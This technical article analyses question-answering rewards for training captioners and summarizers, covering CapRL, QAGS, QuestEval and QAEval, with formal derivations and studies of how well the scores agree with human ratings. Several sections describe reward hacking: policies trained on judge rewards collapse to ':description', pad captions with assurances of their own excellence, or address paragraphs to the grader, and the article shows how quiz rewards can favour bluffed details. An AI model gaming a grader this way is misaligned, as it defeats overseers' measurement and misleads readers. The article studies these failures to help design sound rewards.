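# What question-answering rewards measure when a model is trained to maximize them

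## How a question-answering reward is built

A question-answering reward is a training signal for models that write about a source, for example by summarizing an article, captioning a photograph or explaining a chart. To compute it, the trainers give the written text to a second model that cannot see the source, ask it questions about the source, and give a higher reward the more it answers correctly. Researchers first used such scores to compare finished summaries. Since at least 2018 they have also used them in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the ones that earned high numbers.

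A model trained to maximize the score adapts to whatever raises it, so a rising score could come from better texts or from texts that merely suit the quiz.

### One caption through the pipeline

In a typical question-answering reward, the model being trained (the policy) writes a text about a source, such as an image or a news article. A question writer (a person, a rule or another model) produces questions about the source and an answer key. The reader is the model that answers the questions from the text alone, and the quiz score is the share it gets right.

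*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains an image captioner this way and explains the idea with a photograph of a frisbee. Before training starts, the question writer, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that accepts both images and text, writes five multiple-choice questions with answers for each image. Suppose one question is "What color is the frisbee?" and the correct answer is "red". The policy, a much smaller model of the same family, receives the photograph and is told to describe it in a caption. The reader, a small text-only model, then receives the caption, the question and its options. If the caption mentions a "red frisbee", the reader can pick "red" and the caption earns the point. If the caption mentions only a man throwing a toy to a dog, the reader has no information about the frisbee's color and ought to fail.

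The reader can also draw on what it learned before it saw the caption. Xing and colleagues therefore prompt it to rely strictly on the caption, and they include a sample question about the color of a British flag. The sample caption mentions the flag but not its colors, so the correct choice is "Can not answer based on the caption". The reader still has its earlier knowledge despite this instruction, so they also filter the questions beforehand. A model attempts each question several times with the image and several times without it, and they keep the question only if accuracy is high with the image and low without it. About 75,000 images had usable questions after this filtering.

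Scoring is then mechanical. The reader's choice either matches the key or doesn't, and the reward for a caption $c$ is the average over $N$ questions:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{reader}(c,\ \text{shuffle}(q_k)) = a_k\,\big]$$

Here $q_k$ is a question drawn at random from those about the image, $a_k$ is its keyed answer, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Three matches in four draws give a reward of 0.75. The same question can be drawn more than once, so if an image has only one surviving question, that question is asked $N$ times.

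The options are shuffled because language models tend to favor certain answer positions. If a reader picks the first option whenever it is unsure, and the correct answer, "red", is always listed first, a caption that never mentions the frisbee earns the point every time. With four options in a new random order at each presentation, that reader picks "red" about one time in four, and averaging over several draws reduces the effect of chance. Xing and colleagues trained captioners with one, two, four and eight draws per caption, and the results on five question-answering benchmarks averaged 47.3, 47.6, 48.4 and 48.3 percent. They attribute the lower score at one draw to option bias. That may be right, but a single draw is also a noisier measurement, and their comparison does not separate the two explanations.

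### From a score to a change in the policy

A reward on its own changes nothing; the training method has to turn it into an adjustment of the policy. CapRL uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For one image, the policy writes a group of different captions. Each receives its reward $R_i$, and the trainers compare that reward with the group's average:

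$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. The update raises the probability of captions with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If four captions score 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, the last becomes more likely, the first becomes less likely, and the two in the middle get no push from the reward. A separate penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as.

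Only differences within the group matter, then. A question that the reader gets right whichever caption it reads adds the same amount to every score and cancels out. The policy moves toward whatever distinguishes the captions that pass from those that fail, which might be a mention of the frisbee's color, sheer length, or a layout in which this particular reader finds things easily. Because the reward is a single number, it doesn't show why a caption passed.

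The policy normally never sees the questions. In CapRL, it receives the image and the instruction, and only the reader receives the questions. The policy therefore cannot simply state the keyed answers for the current image. It has to write for the kinds of question that earned it reward on thousands of earlier images. If the question writer often asks about colors, naming colors will tend to raise the policy's reward. Hiding the questions rules out the crudest form of cheating, but it also gives the question writer a lot of influence over what the policy writes.

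Designers use that influence on purpose. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and added questions about when things happen, such as the moment a man first opens a blue door, to encourage captions with precise times. It also drew questions from more than one model to dilute the biases of any single question writer. After training, the captioner describes new images and videos without using any questions.

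### Coverage and factual consistency

CapRL draws its questions from the source, so they test coverage, meaning how much of the source's content a reader can recover from the text. Questions drawn from a human-written reference summary also test coverage, but only of what one person thought worth keeping.

A different design starts from the written text and tests its factual consistency, meaning whether it agrees with the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, generate questions from the summary, have a model answer each one from the summary and again from the source, and measure how far the two answers agree. In their example, a machine-written summary of a rugby match report credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. When asked who scored their first try, the model answers Sinfield from the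 summary and Joel Moon from the report, and the mismatch exposes the error. A coverage quiz would have caught the error only if a question about the source happened to be about that try.

The consistency design also has a gap. Wang and colleagues point out that a summary copying the whole source gets a perfect score. In principle, a summary of one true sentence does too, since every question about that sentence has the same answer in the summary and the source.

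Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, therefore joined the two halves. For a source $D$ and a summary $S$, their precision is the average overlap between the answers found in $D$ and the answers in $S$, over questions generated from $S$. Their recall is the share of questions generated from $D$ that $S$ can answer, with more weight on questions that a human summary would probably address. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two,

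$$\frac{2 \cdot \text{Prec} \cdot \text{Rec}}{\text{Prec} + \text{Rec}},$$

which stays low if either half is low.

The recall half gives credit when the model judges a question answerable from the summary, without checking the answer. Scialom and colleagues did this so that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" would count alike, and they acknowledge that a summary with a wrong answer can receive credit. Multiple-choice questions, as in CapRL, mostly avoid this trade-off because the options fix the wording in advance.

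### Why designers turned to quizzes

In 1998, Hongyan Jing and colleagues were already judging summaries by whether people could answer questions from them. Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019) automated the test as APES in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*. They take a human-written reference summary, blank out one name at a time ("____ beat Burnley 1-0"), and have a trained model fill the blanks using the summary under evaluation. The APES score is the percentage of blanks the model fills correctly.

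Question-answering metrics were meant to improve on ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. Wang and colleagues show that adding "not" to the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses its meaning, though nearly all the words still match. Eyal and colleagues tested the same weakness by scrambling the word order of the reference summaries. The scrambled text still scored 100 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, but its APES score fell from 85.5 to 30.9.

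The same reader filled only 61.1 percent of the blanks when given the full articles, well below its score on the short reference summaries, because it had to find each answer among many distracting names. A quiz score therefore depends on how easily a particular reader can find the answers in a text, as well as on whether the text contains them.

A year before APES was introduced as an evaluation metric, *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2018) had already used fill-in-the-blank questions to train a summarizer. Its reader learned during training, whereas CapRL's stays fixed. A follow-up, *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019), explained the underlying idea that a good summary should work as a "document surrogate" for someone with questions about the document. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics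 for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) then generated questions from the article itself, which removed the need for a human reference, and used the resulting scores as rewards.

Scialom and colleagues wanted to replace ROUGE because of a 2017 experiment by Romain Paulus and colleagues, who trained one summarizer only to maximize ROUGE and another, in the usual way, to imitate human summaries. Human raters preferred the one trained by imitation. A summarizer trained on both objectives did best, so ROUGE had some value as a training signal but was not enough on its own.

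The other alternative is a judge reward, where a model grades the text directly and nobody writes any questions. Xing and colleagues tried two judges, and both runs failed. One judge gave higher scores to short captions, and the policy's output shrank until it was only the string ":description". With the other, which gave higher scores to long captions, the policy learned to add irrelevant material, including repeated assurances that the caption was excellent. They conclude that judge rewards for captions are fundamentally unreliable, which seems stronger than the evidence supports, because both judges were small models working from a short prompt that asked for a single overall score. Still, the general hazard is real. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also found that policies learned to exploit flaws in the judges that graded them, in their case on mathematics problems.

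Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a measured reward as hackable with respect to the true goal if there are two policies where the first scores higher on the measured reward and the second scores higher on the true goal. The paper gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with three equally important rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic gets a higher reward than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, even though it leaves the house dirtier.

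If a photograph contains three facts worth reporting and the questions cover only one, a caption with that fact alone outscores a caption with the other two. Adding questions reduces this mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all possible policies are considered, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank policies exactly as the true goal does and those that give every policy the same score.

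Their standard is deliberately strict, and a reward that fails it can still train a good captioner. Yang and colleagues call the correct-or-incorrect signal "hard-to-hack", and it may well be harder to hack than the judges above. They still add a length penalty to their reward, because a policy could inflate its score with long, redundant captions that happen to cover more answers.

Four worries about quiz scores follow from the way the pieces fit together:

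- The reader may already know the answers, or guess them from the wording of the question. Points earned that way owe nothing to the text.
- The questions may be skewed. A question writer that likes colors, names and numbers will produce a policy that supplies colors, names and numbers, whatever else the source contains.
- Length may pay. Every additional detail is another chance to match the key, and unless the designers add a penalty, nothing in the basic formula charges for the extra words.
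- A text may get the reader through the quiz without conveying any understanding. Stating that the frisbee is red is all that a caption needs to do, but an explanation that hands over the answer and leaves out the reasoning would earn the same point.

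## What the score adds up to, worked out formally

A quiz score counts both the answers that the reader found in the text and those it would have got right anyway. A little algebra separates the two and shows which facts a policy is rewarded for including.

### Coverage and leakage in one score

Take one text and divide the questions about its source into those the text supports, meaning that it contains the information needed to answer them, and all the others. Let $c$ be the share of questions the text supports, $a$ the reader's accuracy on those questions, and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. The expected quiz score is

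$$S = c\,a + (1-c)\,b = b + c\,(a-b).$$

Suppose the text supports 40 percent of the questions, and the reader gets 95 percent of those right and 45 percent of the rest. Blind guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so a reader that can already answer a little over a quarter of the unsupported questions and guesses the others would get about 45 percent. The score is $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.65$, which is 25 points too high as a measure of coverage. If the reader would also get 45 percent of the supported questions right without the text, an empty page would score 0.45, so the text adds only 0.20.

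Leakage also makes improvement harder to see. If the policy learns to support another tenth of the questions, the score rises by $0.1 \times (0.95 - 0.45) = 0.05$. If $b$ were 0.25, the same improvement would add 0.07.

Comparing texts within a group, as CapRL does, removes part of the problem. If text $i$ supports a share $c_i$ of the questions, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for the whole group, its distance from the group's average is

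$$S_i - \bar{S} = (a-b)(c_i - \bar{c}).$$

The standalone $b$ has cancelled, but the $b$ in the slope $(a-b)$ remains. A caption that supports 50 percent of the questions still scores only 0.05 higher than one that supports 40 percent. With a reader that has less prior knowledge, the gap would have been 0.07.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is itself proportional to $(a-b)$, so the slope would cancel too if every score were exact. But each score is an average over a few questions, and the division scales up the noise along with the signal. If the questions are independent, telling those two captions apart equally reliably takes about 75 percent more questions per caption when $b$ is 0.45 than when it is 0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, when each output earns either 0 or 1, subtracting an average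 leaves the objective unchanged, while the division gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The policy nearly always passes on very leaky sources, so the division restores some of the weight they lose because their slope is shallow.

One experiment is consistent with this. Xing and colleagues trained one captioner on questions that had passed their leakage filter and another on questions the filter had rejected. On a benchmark about infographics, the untrained model scored 40.2, the one trained on rejected questions 58.9, and the one trained on questions that passed 60.2. Across five benchmarks, the captioner trained on rejected questions scored 1.1 points lower on average than the other trained captioner. A shallower slope would have roughly this effect, because the policy would still learn, but less well. The test is a mild one, though,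 because the filter was strict and some of the rejected questions barely leaked.

### Which facts pay

So far $b$ has been a single number, but some answers are much easier to guess than others. Suppose there are ten equally likely questions. Without the text, the reader gets four of them right 90 percent of the time and the other six 15 percent of the time, which again averages 0.45. Now compare two texts that each support four questions, with $a = 0.95$ throughout. A text that supports the four easy questions scores 0.47, and one that supports four of the hard questions scores 0.77. The scores differ by 30 points even though coverage and closed-book accuracy are the same for both texts.

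To write this generally, let $w_j$ be the probability that question $j$ comes up, and give each question its own $a_j$ and $b_j$. Then

$$S = \sum_j w_j b_j + \sum_{j\ \text{supported}} w_j\,(a_j - b_j).$$

The first sum is the same for every text. The policy can influence only the second, which adds $w_j(a_j - b_j)$ for each question $j$ that the text supports. If the reader would guess a blue sky 90 percent of the time, a caption that mentions it gains $0.05w$. Mentioning the red frisbee, with $b = 0.25$, gains $0.70w$, or 14 times as much. Mentioning an orange sky, which the reader would almost never guess, gains even more.

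Whether it is a fault to give little reward for guessable facts depends on who will use the text. A summary for a well-informed colleague should focus on what the colleague doesn't know. If the eventual audience knows about as much as the reader model, this is efficient. It is a fault if the audience knows less, or if someone has to be able to check the expected facts as well as the surprising ones. A medical note should record that the patient had no fever even if any reader would have assumed so. CapRL's captions were partly meant for training other models, which is an awkward case. A text-only reader may not need the detail that the banana is yellow, but a model that is still learning to connect words with pictures might.

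### What an extra fact earns

Adding a true fact with weight $w$ raises the score by $w(a-b)$, which is positive whenever the text helps the reader at all. Adding a fact or a falsehood that no question tests leaves the score unchanged. Without a length penalty, the score therefore encourages longer text, because the best policy includes every fact that a question might test and can add untested material without lowering its score.

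Suppose the designers charge a price $\lambda$ for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a fact takes $\ell$ tokens to state. A policy that maximizes the reward keeps the fact only if

$$w\,(a-b) > \lambda\,\ell.$$

Let $\lambda$ be 0.001 and let the questions about the frisbee and the sky each have a weight of 0.05. "Red" adds 0.035 to the reward and incurs a length penalty of about 0.001, so the model keeps it. "Under a blue sky" adds 0.0025 and incurs a penalty of about 0.004, so the model drops it. Any penalty above zero removes facts that no question asks about. It also removes unasked falsehoods that take up extra words, but the penalty is the same for a true word and a false one of the same length, such as "metal" and "wooden" for a metal bench.

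In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, an AI system optimizes a measure that depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. If the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the measure ends at its minimum, since any resources spent on it could have raised an attribute the measure includes. In question answering, the resource is tokens, and the minimum for an unscored fact is leaving it out. They also prove that the loss to people can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. That result applies less well here because leaving out a fact does limited damage.

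They propose changing the measure repeatedly as optimization proceeds. For a quiz, that must mean changing the kinds of question, because a fresh batch from the same question writer has the same weights $w_j$ and so creates the same incentives. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives a similar neglect result from an economic model of agents with several tasks, and adds an index meant to predict, before a system is deployed, which aspects of quality will suffer. For a quiz, $w(a-b)/\ell$ would be a rough version of such an index. Designers can estimate $w$ from a sample of questions and $b$ by quizzing the reader without the text.

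A related reward gives a more hopeful result. In Lu, Wang and colleagues' *VCap* (2026), a model compares a caption with a reference caption and uses the image to settle disagreements. Their analysis treats the reference as a random sample of $m$ facts from the $N$ facts in the image. If a caption states $n$ facts correctly, the chance that it covers the whole sample is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{n-i}{N-i}.$$

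With ten facts in the image and three in the sample, the chance that a caption contains all three sampled facts is 47 percent if it includes eight of the ten, 70 percent if it includes nine, and 100 percent if it includes all ten. A different sample size changes how quickly the chance rises, but the best caption still includes every fact, so a captioner trained with a weak reference can in principle surpass it.

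The argument assumes that the sample is drawn evenly from all the facts. Without a penalty for length, it is enough for each fact to have some chance of being sampled, though a question writer that never asks about backgrounds fails even this condition. With a penalty on each token, each fact also needs enough weight that the expected reward for stating it exceeds the penalty for the words it takes. Invented details are also a weak point in the model, because a single false statement goes undetected whenever it concerns something outside the sample, which happens seven times in ten in the example.

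A length penalty or cap can also make captions too short. If $\lambda$ is too high, adding almost any fact lowers the reward. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) argue that a constraint on caption length needs a lower limit as well as the upper limit common for reasoning models. A lower limit prevents captions from collapsing, but the quiz score still doesn't depend on what fills the remaining space.

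### Wrong details and confident guesses

A false statement does cost something when a question touches it, because it can lead the reader away from an answer it might have guessed. Let $d$ be the share of questions on which the text misleads the reader, and $m$ the reader's accuracy on those (no longer the sample size). The score becomes

$$S = c\,a + d\,m + (1-c-d)\,b.$$

In the original example, suppose $m$ is 0.05. Misleading the reader on a tenth of the questions lowers the score by 0.04 when $b$ is 0.45 and by only 0.02 when $b$ is 0.25. A false statement reduces a less knowledgeable reader's accuracy by less, so it lowers the policy's score by less.

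This matters when the policy isn't sure what it is looking at. Say it can name a detail and has a probability $q$ of being right. Stating the detail beats leaving it out if

$$q > \frac{b-m}{a-m}.$$

With $b = 0.45$ the threshold is 44 percent, and with $b = 0.25$ it is 22 percent. If the reader follows CapRL's instruction to say that it can't answer when the caption lacks the information, $b$ falls to about zero and almost any guess is worth stating. Measures against leakage therefore strengthen the reward for coverage, but they also lower the confidence the policy needs before it gains by stating a guess as fact.

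A scoring rule from educational testing would help. It gives one point for a right answer, zero for an omitted one, and $-1/(K-1)$ for a wrong one, where $K$ is the number of options. If the reader believes whatever the text states and abstains when the text doesn't give an answer, a guess by the policy raises the expected score only if its probability $q$ of being right is above $1/K$, or 25 percent with four options. Designers who want more caution can increase the penalty. If a wrong answer loses a full point, the policy should guess only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

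### Correcting for guessing

Test designers introduced that rule to correct for guessing by people. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the reasoning. Assume that a person either knows an answer or picks blindly among the options. With four options, there will be about one lucky guess for every three wrong answers, so the examiners subtract a point for every three wrong answers. When nobody omits a question, dividing by the number of questions gives

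$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K},$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 when every answer is right.

The correction can change how a result looks. In *LineupRL*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a captioner for charts of time series, such as hourly temperatures, with a CapRL-style quiz as one of their comparison methods. Accuracy on its four-option questions rose from 28.7 to 61.9 percent, which becomes 5 to 49 percent after the correction. The starting model's captions had barely helped this reader do better than blind guessing.

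The formula is right about coverage only if $a = 1$ and $b = 1/K$. In the worked example it turns 0.65 into 0.53, still well above the true coverage of 0.40, because the reader knew some answers already. With good estimates of $a$ and $b$, the first equation of this section gives coverage directly:

$$c = \frac{S-b}{a-b} = \frac{0.65-0.45}{0.95-0.45} = 0.40.$$

Estimating $b$ takes care because it is the accuracy on only the questions that the given text leaves unsupported. In the ten-question example, it was 0.15 for one text and 0.65 for the other, while closed-book accuracy on the full set was 0.45.

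Test researchers have long distrusted the assumption that people either know the answer or guess blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible". The obvious problem is partial knowledge. In Frary's example, a person knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. By guessing among the rest, that person will get about five right and still have 1⅔ points after the correction. A language model that can dismiss a silly option gains in the same way. Misinformation lowers the score, and a reader misled by a text can end up below zero. Freeman's *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (1952) adds another problem, preferences for certain answer positions.

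The correction does not affect GRPO training if the reader always answers and every question has the same number of options. Frary points out that the corrected score is then the raw score, rescaled and shifted. GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's average, and removes the rescaling when it divides by the standard deviation. The correction is still useful for reporting results, but its penalty for wrong answers affects training only if the reader can abstain.

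Corrected scores from different quizzes still aren't comparable. In their main method, Zhang and colleagues had a frozen model read a caption and pick the described series out of four. The trained captioner reached a corrected score of 0.98 when the three wrong candidates were random, and 0.87 when they closely resembled the right one. But the captions from the higher-scoring run were worse. They implied 35 percent of the reference captions, compared with 51 percent for the other run. With random candidates, stating the approximate level of the series was enough for the frozen model to pick it out, so describing its shape added little to the captioner's reward.

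### When every text scores the same

If all the sampled texts about a source get the same score, every advantage is zero and the quiz contributes nothing to the update. This is called saturation, and it can happen because every text lets the reader answer all the questions or because the reader can answer them without the text.

Many groups can be unanimous, with every text passing or every text failing, well before the policy is perfect. Suppose each text faces one question and passes independently with probability $p$. A group of $G$ texts is then unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is 3 percent when $p$ is 0.65 and 66 percent when $p$ is 0.95. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups of eight at 44 percent. Averaging several questions per text allows more differences between scores but doesn't raise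 the maximum score.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, handles this by discarding unanimous groups and sampling others until the batch is full, which lets it reach the same performance faster. For quizzes, this saves computing time but doesn't help with the discarded sources. All eight captions of a photograph can pass every question and still omit half of what it shows, and only new questions would train the policy to improve them.

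Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a model can learn very slowly even from a reward that ranks outputs perfectly, if the reward gives likely outputs nearly equal scores. As the variance of the reward shrinks, the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. When leakage cuts the slope from 0.7 to 0.5, the part of the variance that comes from coverage roughly halves, and this lower bound rises by about 25 percent. Because this is only a lower bound, and for idealized training without GRPO's division, actual training need not slow by the same amount. They also prove that the same reward can give clearly different scores to one model's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's, so a strong captioner may learn little from a quiz that works for a weak one.

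A saturated reward isn't evidence of good texts either. Zhang and colleagues also trained a captioner with a judge reward, and its scores settled at the maximum with almost no variation within groups. By then, 99.9 percent of its captions ended with a paragraph addressed to the grader.

### Facts that depend on each other

The sums above assume that each fact adds to the score independently, which is often wrong. A question about which of two runners finished first may need both finishing times. Adding only one doesn't raise the score, so a policy that tries one addition at a time gets no signal that it is halfway there. Other facts can substitute for each other. Once a caption mentions snow, the reader will probably guess that it is winter, so saying so adds little. It is then debatable whether the caption "supports" the question about the season or has only raised $b$. The choice changes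 the estimate of coverage but not the score.

The reader's accuracy $a$ also depends on the rest of the text, as the APES results showed. Suppose a text supports 80 percent of the questions, and an extra paragraph makes the reader one percentage point less accurate on all of them. The paragraph then raises the score only if its new facts add more than 0.008. The score can therefore penalize length even if the designers don't add a length penalty, though the effect is very small when the reader handles long texts well.

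### What the policy maximizes

Put exactly, the policy is maximizing the expected share of correct answers that this reader gives to questions from this distribution after reading the text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_j w_j \Pr(\text{reader answers } j \text{ correctly} \mid T)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ a text it writes, and a further average runs over the training sources. Changing the reader can change which text wins. In the ten-question example, one text scored 0.47 and the other 0.77. Give both to a reader that has a 25 percent chance on every unsupported question, and both score 0.53.

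Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. This general warning adds little to the equations above, but there are more precise versions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results for a system that selects ever more strongly for a measure equal to the true goal plus an error. Selection stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, but further selection can make the true outcome worse if extreme errors are much more common.

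A quiz score can't exceed 1, so the policy can't keep raising it indefinitely, and what matters is which texts share the top score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of different behaviors with the same reward an equivalence class. For a quiz, the top class includes both a full, accurate description and a text that gets every asked fact right and invents everything else. With a per-token penalty, the shorter text scores higher. Without one, which text the policy writes depends on how it wrote before training and how strongly the trainers hold it to that. The quiz neither rewards nor penalizes inventing details of a kind that never comes up. But the policy doesn't see the questions, so a habit of bluffing that raises the score on details that do come up could easily spread to the ones that don't.

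## Studies that compare quiz scores with human judgments

Researchers usually support a quiz score by showing that it agrees with human judgment. They have people rate a set of finished summaries, then calculate how strongly the ratings correlate with the scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no such relation. Pearson's coefficient uses the values, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. Kendall's compares the number of pairs of texts ordered the same way by the scores and the ratings with the number ordered in opposite ways.

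Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2022. Models such as BERT, T5 and ELECTRA answered the quiz questions. These models are far weaker than current language models, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest.

### The 2019 comparison with ROUGE

In 2019, Scialom and colleagues ran an early test of their article-based questions on 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each summarized by three systems. They used existing ratings from crowd workers, who had scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well a summary captured the important parts of the article.

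The most successful quiz metric was the reader's confidence, which is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Its Spearman correlation with human judgments was 0.33 for readability and 0.31 for relevance. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a human reference, reached only 0.13 and 0.18.

The quiz metric had the highest correlation, but 0.31 is weak. Its square is about 0.10, so ranking the summaries by reader confidence accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in their relevance ranks. The advantage also depended on using confidence. When Scialom and colleagues scored the overlap between the reader's answer and the correct one instead, the correlations were 0.08 with readability and 0.20 with relevance. That is hardly better than ROUGE-L on relevance and worse on readability. A reward that counts right and wrong answers, like CapRL's,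 is closer to the overlap version.

The comparison also tested ROUGE under harder conditions than the quizzes. All three systems came from the 2017 experiment by Paulus and colleagues. Two had been trained on ROUGE-L and none on a quiz score, so the study tested ROUGE, but not the quizzes, on some texts optimized for the measure itself.

Part of the result didn't hold up in 2021, when Scialom and colleagues retested the metric on SummEval, a dataset in which three experts rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. The metric's Pearson correlation was 0.26 with relevance but −0.03 with fluency. The earlier link with readability may have come from the crowd workers' ratings. Their readability and relevance ratings correlated at 0.77, so a metric that tracked one would have appeared to track the other.

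### Checking facts against the source

Metrics for factual consistency did better on some data. Wang and colleagues' QAGS metric compares answers drawn from a summary with answers drawn from the article. To test it, they had three crowd workers judge whether each summary sentence agreed with the article. Each summary's human score was the share of its sentences that the majority accepted. On 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the human scores, compared with 0.30 for the best competing metric.

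On 239 summaries from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, QAGS had a correlation of only 0.17 with human ratings, and the best competing metric had 0.13. XSum summaries reword the article much more heavily than the CNN and Daily Mail summaries do, which makes them harder for both metrics and people to judge. Agreement among the crowd workers (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.51 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 on XSum. No metric can correlate strongly with ratings that noisy, so the ratings may explain some of the low correlation.

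The correlation with human judgments on CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 0.42 with five questions per summary to 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50. This is a reason for some caution about training rewards that use only a handful of questions per text. Surprisingly, a more accurate question-answering model did slightly worse (0.51).

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) tested a similar metric, FEQA, on harder cases by excluding sentences copied straight from the article. They collected human judgments on 200 sentences for each combination of system and dataset. For the BERTSUM system, 95 percent of judgments on CNN and Daily Mail sentences were "faithful", compared with 61 percent on XSum sentences. FEQA was the only metric they tested that correlated with the human judgments on XSum. Questions plausibly have an advantage over word overlap there, because a heavily reworded sentence can share few words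 with the article and still be true.

### Ranking systems and ranking single summaries

*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2021) introduced QAEval. Like APES, QAEval takes its questions from a human reference summary, but it asks about every noun phrase, not only names. In a sample of reference summaries, these questions covered 91 percent of the units of content that experts marked by hand, while questions about names covered 57 percent.

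How well quiz scores agree with human judgments depends heavily on whether the metric is used to rank systems or individual summaries. On the SummEval ratings, QAEval ranked the 16 systems by average score in nearly the same order as the experts did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for APES and 0.62 for ROUGE-1. When it ranked the 16 summaries of a single article, the correlation averaged 0.29, compared with 0.26 for ROUGE-1. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth suspect that averaging cancels out the question-answering model's mistakes. On another dataset, the score for one summary was based on about 110 questions, and the score for a system on more than 5,000.

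The correlation for single summaries, 0.29, is the more relevant figure for a training reward because GRPO also compares texts about the same source. Eight captions from one policy probably differ less than summaries from 16 systems, so agreement with human judgments within a training group could be even lower.

Training averages over thousands of groups, however, so random mistakes in the metric slow learning without pushing the policy in a wrong direction. Systematic mistakes do push it in a wrong direction, and averaging makes that push more reliable. For example, if a reader finds answers more easily in lists than in paragraphs, every group pushes the policy toward lists. A correlation of 0.91 across systems can't rule this out, because those systems may not have differed much in how often they wrote lists.

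### Which parts of the metric matter

To find the weak points of QAEval, Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth replaced its components with human work. Human-written questions brought no improvement, and the problems lay in answering and marking. In summaries from the TAC 2008 benchmark, only 14 percent of the questions had an answer in the summary under evaluation, and the question-answering model was poor at recognizing which ones. When it answered an answerable question, a human marker accepted 84 percent of its answers, while an exact-match test accepted 31 percent. With human answers and human marking, the Pearson correlation with human judgments of single summaries rose from 0.31 to 0.58. That comparison covered only ten sets of articles, though, and the same replacement made no clear difference on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

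QuestEval combines questions from the source with questions from the summary. Scialom and colleagues averaged its Pearson correlations with the four SummEval ratings (consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance). Questions from either one alone averaged about 0.28, and the combination averaged 0.34. On consistency, however, the questions from the summary alone had a higher correlation (0.47) than the full metric (0.42). Giving more weight to questions that a human summary would probably address raised the correlation with relevance only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.392.

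In QuestEval, the experts' relevance ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the share of important questions that a summary answered, and −0.06 with the share of unimportant questions it answered. An unweighted coverage reward would give credit for answering the unimportant questions, even though the experts did not.

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) made the most systematic comparison of components. The task was to decide whether a summary contained any factual error. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, for which guessing gives 50 percent. The researchers found the best combination on validation data from six datasets, then changed one component at a time.

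| Change to the best version | Balanced accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| No change | 77.5 |
| Ask only about names | 66.4 |
| Use the weakest question generator | 67.0 |
| Ignore whether questions are answerable | 67.4 |
| Accept only exactly matching answers | 68.4 |
| Use the weakest reader | 75.7 |

The choice of reader made little difference, but each of the other changes lowered the result by 9 to 11 points. Ignoring answerability meant keeping questions that had no answer even in the summary, and no longer giving a score of zero when the source had no answer.

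The large effect of the question generator is consistent with the finding that human-written questions didn't improve QAEval, because QAEval already used the best generator in this comparison. That generator matched human questions in one study and beat weaker generators in the other. In a multiple-choice reward like CapRL's, checking the answer is trivial, so the choice and wording of the questions matter even more.

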